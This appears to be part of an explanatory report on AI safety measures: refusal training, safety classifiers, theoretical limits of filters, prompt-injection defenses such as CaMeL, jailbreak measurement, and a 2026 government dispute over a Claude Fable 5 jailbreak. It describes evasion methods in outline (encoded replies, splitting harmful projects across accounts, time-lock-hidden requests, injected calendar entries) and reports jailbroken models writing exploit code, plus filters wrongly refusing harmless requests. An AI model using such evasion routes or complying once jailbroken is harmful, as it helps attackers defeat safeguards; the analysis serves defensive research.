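| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |

The deeper training made a large difference without making the model refuse more harmless prompts. But it still failed about half the time, and it became less effective as the harmful text got longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training moves the point of failure further into the reply instead of removing it. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model they regard as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These figures may slightly understate how often the models refused, because a refusal counted only if a recognised refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens.

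Their own method doesn't change the model's weights. At intervals during a reply, software briefly inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple classifier then reads the model's internal activity at that marker and stops the reply if the activity indicates harm. The method caught nearly 100% of harmful replies up to 2,500 tokens long in all the open-weight models tested. It also cut the success rate of several well-known jailbreak techniques from over 50% to under 3%.

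The result suggests that a tuned model often has information that its reply is harmful while writing it. Ordinary tuning links that information to a refusal at the start of the reply but not later. The method works as a safety classifier built from the model's internal activity, so an attacker who knows about it could look for wording that evades it.

More recent training methods also aim to affect more than the first words of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model in stages and compares the result with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models, though this doesn't necessarily make the models 2.7 times as hard to jailbreak. The models trained in stages were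 also more robust when a reply had already begun harmfully.

Another approach is to teach the model why it should refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the example replies used in safety training into the refusal statement and the reason for it, then trained models on the reasons alone. The models refused fewer harmless requests and only rarely became less safe. Training on stock refusals had encouraged the models to react to superficial features of a request, such as an alarming word, rather than its meaning. The study covered models with up to 80 billion parameters.

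In late 2024, OpenAI described a method in which its reasoning models learn the text of its safety policies and work through the relevant parts before they answer. The company reported that this made the models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. A model that reasons about a policy can recognise a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording, which it couldn't do by matching memorised phrases. But the model generates this reasoning too, so a prompt can influence it like any other text the model writes.

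### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Alignment tuning can also make a model less truthful. Developers often tune a model on example answers written by people, and these answers can include facts the model has not learned. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of the facts in the tuning data were new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had learned before tuning. Stopping the training early avoided most of these additional errors.

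One explanation is that these examples make the model practise giving answers its weights don't support, so along with the facts it may learn to answer whether or not it has the information. Developers can instead use tuning to adjust how the model uses what it learned in pretraining, and supply new facts through retrieval.

They can also change the training answers for unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", but R-Tuning, which does this, didn't make a model's remaining answers more reliable. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It separates hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. A model makes the first kind of error if it gives the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace, and the second if it has learned nothing about her and names a random city.

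Researchers trained models on 1,000 hallucinated answers relabelled as refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. When the hallucinations came from recalling a wrong but related fact, the trained models declined only 33% of new questions that led to the same kind of error. Training on the other kind of hallucination worked better for similar questions, but those models declined only 28% of the questions that led to related-fact errors. A model's internal activity when it recalls a wrong but related fact closely resembles its activity when it recalls a correct one, so tuning has no consistent signal to link to "I don't know".

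This fits *HalluHard*'s finding that models guess more about obscure subjects than about invented ones. The errors that most resemble knowledge are probably the hardest to remove, but training can still work. *TruthRL* used a three-way reward to teach models to abstain selectively.

### Why rewards for right answers distort confidence

GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it, and the formula for the tuned model's probabilities shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities are accurate across many similar questions. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two answers have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 20$, tuning multiplies the odds in favor of the first answer by $e^{20 \times 0.2}$, or about 55. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 82,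 so the model now gives the first answer almost 99% of the time, even though that answer is still right in only 60% of cases.

The tuned model gets more questions right because it no longer picks the less likely answer 40% of the time, but its probabilities no longer match how often it is right. This loss of calibration comes from a particular reward, so tuning doesn't have to cause it. A developer who wants both accuracy and calibration can reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, or reward abstaining more than a wrong answer.

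### When more truthful models refuse less

Improving either a model's truthfulness or its safety may weaken the other. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing methods that make a model more truthful by adjusting its internal activity. Both made Llama 3 8B more likely to comply with harmful requests.

They then looked for a single direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to hallucination. To find it, they trained a very small add-on to give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Pushing the activity the opposite way should make the model more truthful. The table shows the effect of pushing harder.

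| Strength of the push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies on AdvBench | Unsafe replies on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

With this method, a developer couldn't make this model substantially more truthful without losing much of its safety. At strength 2, accuracy is about a point higher, which may be chance, and the model still refuses nearly all harmful requests. Raising the strength to 3 adds 4.6 points of accuracy but makes unsafe replies more than ten times as common on both tests.

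Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause of the trade-off in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. They switched heads off one at a time and measured how the probabilities of right and wrong answers changed, then did the same for refusals and harmful replies. Many of the heads that contributed most to hallucination also contributed to refusal, so reducing their influence affected both. When they disabled the refusal function of 20 of these shared heads, the model complied with harmful requests much more often. That confirms that these heads contribute to refusal, but it's weaker evidence that the overlap causes the trade-off, since disabling any important refusal heads would have a similar effect.

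Some of the trade-off follows from how they define truthfulness, which counts unnecessary withholding of information against a model. But answering sensitive questions more often doesn't make the answers true. Their example of a truthful reply lists crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures have "44" just before the decimal point, which suggests the model made them up.

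Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to protect refusals during further training. A second small network separates the features for refusal from those for hallucination within the shared heads. At each training step, the method removes the part of the weight update that would change the refusal features. They tested it by training Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions. Ordinary training raised the rate of unsafe replies on AdvBench from 0.77% to 9.23%, while training with the protection lowered it to 0.58%.

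The protected model also did better on ordinary tasks than the model given ordinary training. Mahmoud and colleagues report a gain of about 19 percentage points, based on an average of 56.15% for ordinary training. But the seven scores they list for ordinary training average about 68.7%, so the gain is closer to 6 points.

The method therefore shows that further training doesn't have to weaken refusals. The evidence that it solves the trade-off with truthfulness is weaker. The protected model scored 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 34.8% before training, but on a test of 817 questions that difference could be chance. Nobody has yet shown that the method can preserve refusals while improving truthfulness as much as the strongest intervention did.

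## What filters around a model can and cannot guarantee

Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument applies only to the model itself, but a developer can also use safety classifiers to filter requests and replies. Other proofs show limits on what such filters can achieve, and testers have spent thousands of hours looking for ways past them.

### How a safety classifier reads a conversation

Anthropic built its classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote sample requests and replies on each topic. The researchers added translations, paraphrases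 and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained classifiers to tell the permitted samples from the restricted ones. If a new threat appears, they can add it to the list and generate new samples.

One classifier reads the user's request before the model answers. Another reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates, at every token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so late detection can reveal part of an answer. In one test, an apparent jailbreak turned out to be a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

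On a sample of testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% of the time with the request classifier added, and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers.

### One harmful request in 10,000

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Harmless requests are far more common, so even a small error rate on them produces many wrongful refusals.

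Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. The filter then blocks about 50 harmless requests (9,999 × 0.005) for every harmful request it receives. Even if it catches every harmful request, only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The table shows three thresholds for a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The error rates are invented.

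| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 50,000 (5%) |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 5,000 (0.5%) |
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 (0.05%) |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 19 more harmful requests and blocks 49,500 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a single missed request could help someone make a weapon, but not if the filter is meant to block rude jokes.

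A single block also isn't good evidence of bad intent. At an error rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of being blocked at least once, if the errors are independent. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would be wrongly refused more often than most users.

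### Testing the 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict prototype of their filters, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

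Hardly anyone would use an assistant that refused 44% of requests. Sharma and colleagues also tested a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful refusals on public test sets below fixed limits. This version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), which was not statistically significant.

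In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by these classifiers. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. The system withstood the attacks for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

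Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the challenge. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

Attacks that work only some of the time are less useful for projects with many steps. Sharma and colleagues' most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't try again after a failure. A patient attacker could try again, so the actual protection may be much weaker.

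### The cheaper system of 2026

The 2025 classifiers assessed requests and replies separately, so they could miss a reply that looks harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an "exchange" classifier that reads the reply in the context of the request. The new classifier was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the total computation, they added a first stage that needs little of it. In the final system, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway while writing its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for two open-weight models, a probe needs about 21,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

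The probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If one request in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught every harmful one, four out of five flagged requests were still harmless.

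The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
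| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems, but one discovery is too few to show that the final system is the most robust. Testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts if it were only as robust as the two-stage system without a probe, and about a 12% chance if it were only as robust as the original design.

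Stronger attackers may also break a system that paid testers could not. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the classifiers add about 1% to computation, with an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests. The 87% figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025. The drop is about 32% when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. The large reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

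Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. Because the loss varies so much, they expect attackers can probably find disguises that lower accuracy less.

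### Whether a filter can judge every text correctly

Better training may keep improving these classifiers, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue, first in *LLM Censorship* (2023) and again in *Position* (2024), that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of everything a model might write.

Their clearest case is computer code. No filter can always determine whether a program will ever delete its user's files. A program that runs a harmless calculation and then deletes the files will reach the deletion only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always predict the deletion could therefore determine whether any such calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Rice's theorem extends the proof to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, including whether they are malicious.

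Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce replies of limited length. They also accept that attackers may be unable to find the cases a filter can't decide. The theorem rules out only a filter that blocks every malicious program and passes every harmless one. A filter can still block every malicious program by blocking everything it can't verify as harmless, but it will then block many harmless programs too.

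The next argument from Glukhov and colleagues also covers short replies. They suppose that a model can write its answer in any code the user specifies, and that the filter doesn't know the code. Any harmless-looking reply could then be a forbidden one in code. A filter that has to block every encoded forbidden reply must therefore block everything, and otherwise it must let everything through.

This argument applies to a filter that reads only the reply. The user has to explain the code to the model, so a filter that also reads the request might notice the explanation. Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, and the exchange classifier reads both the request and the reply. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict impossibility result doesn't cover filters that combine requests and replies, though they expect such filters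 to have trouble judging requests that contain complicated instructions. Real models may also be unable to apply every code accurately.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even a filter that judged every text correctly could miss a harmful project made of harmless parts. A user could request the parts in separate conversations, from separate accounts or from different companies' models, and then combine them. No filter would check all the parts together, and each part might have so many ordinary uses that blocking it would be unreasonable.

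In theory, a user can extract a text even through a filter that allows only two different replies, because each reply can carry one bit of information. A text of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, or 48,000 bits in a standard encoding, so extracting it could take about 48,000 questions. A developer would easily notice that many questions from one account, but only a system that always gives the same reply reveals nothing.

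To combine parts, the user must also know which ones the project needs and how they fit together, as Glukhov and colleagues point out. An expert may know this already, but a novice often won't, and the classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices from getting expert help. Developers can make combining parts harder by looking for patterns across an account's conversations, though they can't see what the user asks a competitor's model.

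A developer can get a guarantee by allowing only replies from an approved list, if someone has checked the possible combinations of replies as well as each reply. This is feasible for a small menu of customer-service answers but not for a general assistant. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access controls, which restrict what particular users and sources of text can make a system do.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

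A filter that reads every request is affordable only if it uses much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for sending messages that nobody can read until later. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to open it, and running more computers in parallel doesn't help. In the proof, a puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't. The filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one, so it can't block such prompts without blocking harmless ones at about the same rate.

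The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see its weights or internal activity.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle among them.
- The model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. Ball and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way and acknowledge that it may be contrived. They prove that at least one model exists that no weaker filter can protect. This doesn't mean that no filter can protect Claude or GPT-5. An ordinary model doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles, so the user would have to tell it what to do, and the filter could read those instructions.

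Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum programs that people had considered a theoretical edge case before someone used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. They also prove versions of their result in which the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In these versions, the filter fails even if it has more computing time than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption. These results matter most to a company that puts a filter around a model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

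The main theorem doesn't cover a filter that is as capable as the model, but the developer then has to make sure that the filter itself is safe. Nor does it cover a filter that reads the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. Their conclusion is too strong as a claim about every model, but it is a good reason to build filters that have such access, even though it doesn't guarantee that those filters will work.

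Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read replies, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In that proof, though, a reply counts as harmful because of a hidden message that nobody could extract in any practical amount of time. A user couldn't extract weapon instructions from such a reply either, so the result has little bearing on jailbreaks of that kind. It is more relevant to replies whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain customers.

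### Controlling actions instead of judging text

Developers can get stronger guarantees against indirect prompt injection, which can make an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) carry out an attacker's hidden instructions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note that a filter for suspicious text can't be guaranteed to catch every attack. They recommend designing agents so that untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful side effects.

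CaMeL, a framework by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), follows this approach. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan: read the calendar, format the entries, and email them to the boss.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the calendar entries and formats them.
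3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a security policy.

An attacker could put an entry in the user's calendar with instructions for the agent to forward private files to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the entry, and the quarantined model can't send anything. If an attacker tries to change the recipient's address, the program can block the email because the address came from an untrusted source. The guarantee holds even if neither model recognises the attack, provided that the policy and the program that enforces it are correct.

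The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, not whether the content is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a malicious calendar entry could still change the text of the email to the boss. In the earlier recruiter example, hidden text in a job application could cause the quarantined model to give the candidate a high score.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable task performance. How much performance the agent loses depends on whether it can plan a task before reading untrusted data. Emailing a schedule is easy to plan in advance, but completing everything on today's to-do list isn't, because the actions depend on what the list contains.

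*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related system from Microsoft designed to make such tasks possible. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential they are, and hides untrusted text from the planning model. When the planner needs information from that text, a quarantined model can supply it in a restricted format, such as a yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Its additional machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% when the policy checks were off. With the checks on and OpenAI's o1 as the model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same kind of enforcement.

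An agent can also ask a person to approve any action that the policy would block. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked where data came from needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than one that didn't, and completed as many tasks. Fewer requests should make people less likely to approve them without reading.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose much more performance, because they normally choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had the planner write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks.

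Branches also create a new weakness, because an attacker may be able to influence which one the agent follows without adding any instructions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a basic two-model design. Limiting in advance what each branch could do reduced this to 0% and preserved 97% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. The benchmark has only 101 tasks, though, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

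Another way to restore flexibility is to let the plan change as the agent works. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes tracing each new instruction to its source, blocking those from untrusted sources by default, and having a language model review proposed changes to the plan. That review depends on a model's judgement, so it can't provide the same guarantee as a fixed plan.

The enforcing program can also contain mistakes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such systems can easily lose track of data where their components meet, and that deliberate exceptions to the rules are hard to audit. The paper describes an agent program with computer-checked security theorems. Roughly, the theorems guarantee that changing untrusted data can't affect results that the program labels as trusted. They don't cover information revealed by whether the program finishes.

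### Why this doesn't stop harmful replies

CaMeL can offer a guarantee because ordinary software can track where text came from without understanding it. Knowing where text came from doesn't help prevent harmful replies. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The privileged model would treat the forbidden request as a legitimate task and plan how to carry it out.

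The harm may also come from the reply itself. If a user wants instructions for making a weapon, the system has nothing left to block once it has displayed them. A security policy can prevent a jailbroken agent from ordering chemicals or transferring money by denying it those tools or requiring someone else's approval. To stop the agent from explaining how to make the weapon, the developer still needs a model that doesn't know how, a model that refuses, or a classifier that recognises the explanation.

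## How jailbreak resistance is measured, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Testers measure jailbreak resistance by attacking a model and its classifiers and recording the share of attacks that succeed, called the attack success rate. This rate can be high or low for the same system, depending on the test. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one reported jailbreak mattered, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days.

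### What an attack success rate depends on

The same experiment can produce several different jailbreak success rates. Suppose testers try ten jailbreak techniques on each of 100 forbidden requests, and each technique works on three requests, with no overlap. The success rate is 3% per attempt, but an attacker who tries all ten techniques gets answers to 30% of the requests. If an expert judges that only ten of those answers are detailed enough to be dangerous, the rate falls to 1% per attempt, or 10% per request.

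Many published jailbreak success rates are for a single attempt. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In those tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 19% for Astra and 59% for Neon. The true figures could be lower if a model refuses some requests every time, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

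Measured resistance also depends on the attacker's skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models being tested, and 157,308 of those messages (2.8%) got past the safeguards. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but an average over all participants still understates what the best attackers can do.

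Someone also has to decide which replies count as harmful. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, developers usually grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation, and that one company might consider a finding minor when another ranks it as most severe. Both report jailbreaks to these companies, so they have an interest in the outcome too, but they propose published rules and an independent appeal, which would let outsiders check either side's judgement.

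### Zero successes on a fixed test

Google reported that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 0.7% of the time.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's own results, published in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Carbon 2.5% of the time, Argon 2.3% of the time, and the worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time.

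Both sets of results can be correct. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to work, a 2.5% chance of at least one success would mean a success rate of about 0.17% per attack. A test of 300 such attacks would then record no successes about 60% of the time. Google and Gray Swan may also have used different attacks, since Gray Swan lists a version 2.0 of the benchmark and Google may have run an earlier one.

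A larger test would reduce the role of luck, but it would still cover only attacks already written. Gray Swan collects its attacks from public contests and keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test. But an attacker who wants to compromise Carbon can study its responses and write a new attack, and a fixed set of attacks can't measure how well that would work.

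Google's result is good evidence that Carbon resists known injections much better than most models do. It is only weak evidence about jailbreaks, because a model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page and still follow the same instructions from its user.

### Measuring resistance in hours and dollars

Testers can instead measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for developers, has continued to find jailbreaks in leading models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It also reports that the institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks with tools.

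CNAS doesn't call the Fable 5 jailbreak universal, and Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one. The six-hour figure also applies only to a particular team, and an amateur might need months to find the same jailbreak.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four models under identical conditions. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

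The large difference in cost suggests that safeguards make attacks more expensive. But "held" means only that a model withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Within a week of that announcement, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, wrote that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore meant to keep those abilities from the public.

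Amazon researchers soon found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

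Officials told Wired that the guardrails must be impossible to bypass, and the National Security Agency reportedly confirmed a bypass. The administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, it acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, citing Axios, reports that officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up a clearinghouse to review new models, and of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. An executive order had asked for such reviews, but compliance was supposedly voluntary.

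The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell how much of Mythos 5's ability the technique would unlock, and a flaw in the safeguards of such a capable model could do more damage than the same flaw in a weaker one. But no test can show that a model meets an absolute standard, such as a rule that nobody may ever circumvent its guardrails.

Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day. It repeated its view that perfect jailbreak resistance probably can't be achieved, and said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able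 to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Its factual argument was that the technique had revealed only simple flaws that other public models could also find. Later tests supported this. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

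More than 100 security experts and technology executives sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. According to The Decoder, the letter argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and warned that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. These arguments partly conflict, because defenders lose less if other models can do the same work. The letter better supports the claim that the controls did little to stop attackers, who could also use those other models.

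### What each party stood to gain

Anthropic was defending its main product, and it also ran the tests that made the jailbreak look minor. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed for a stock market listing. The prospect that the government might switch off its models at any time could have deterred investors.

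The government is responsible for national security, but it was already in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials may have been more willing to assume the worst about Anthropic than about a company they trusted.

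Amazon had mixed interests because it sells access to Claude through its cloud service but also develops its own models. Several signatories of the open letter lead security companies, which benefit from having strong models available. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't make any party's claims false. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be important support from within the government, but the public account of it comes from Anthropic.

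### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the reported technique hadn't reached the behaviour its safeguards are mainly meant to prevent. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a request that gets past them may still be one Anthropic would have been willing to allow. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

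Anthropic therefore adds a third grade, the minor jailbreak, to the narrow and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests inside the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, but not clearly harmful ones. Anthropic usually considers narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do little with them beyond their narrow use.

Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor, but the case involving exploit code is less clear-cut. Anthropic's more detailed account of its safeguards lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block, though security professionals also do it legitimately. The case fits Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak only because the definition includes ambiguous requests.

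"Universal" can also mean different things. Anthropic uses the word for a technique that unblocks one class of behaviour, such as cyberattacks. CNAS distinguishes a technique that works on many requests in one field from one that works across several fields. A developer who reports finding no universal jailbreaks therefore needs to specify how many requests a technique must unblock, and in which fields, to count as universal.

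### The new classifier

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that any information the model may still give in the rest isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

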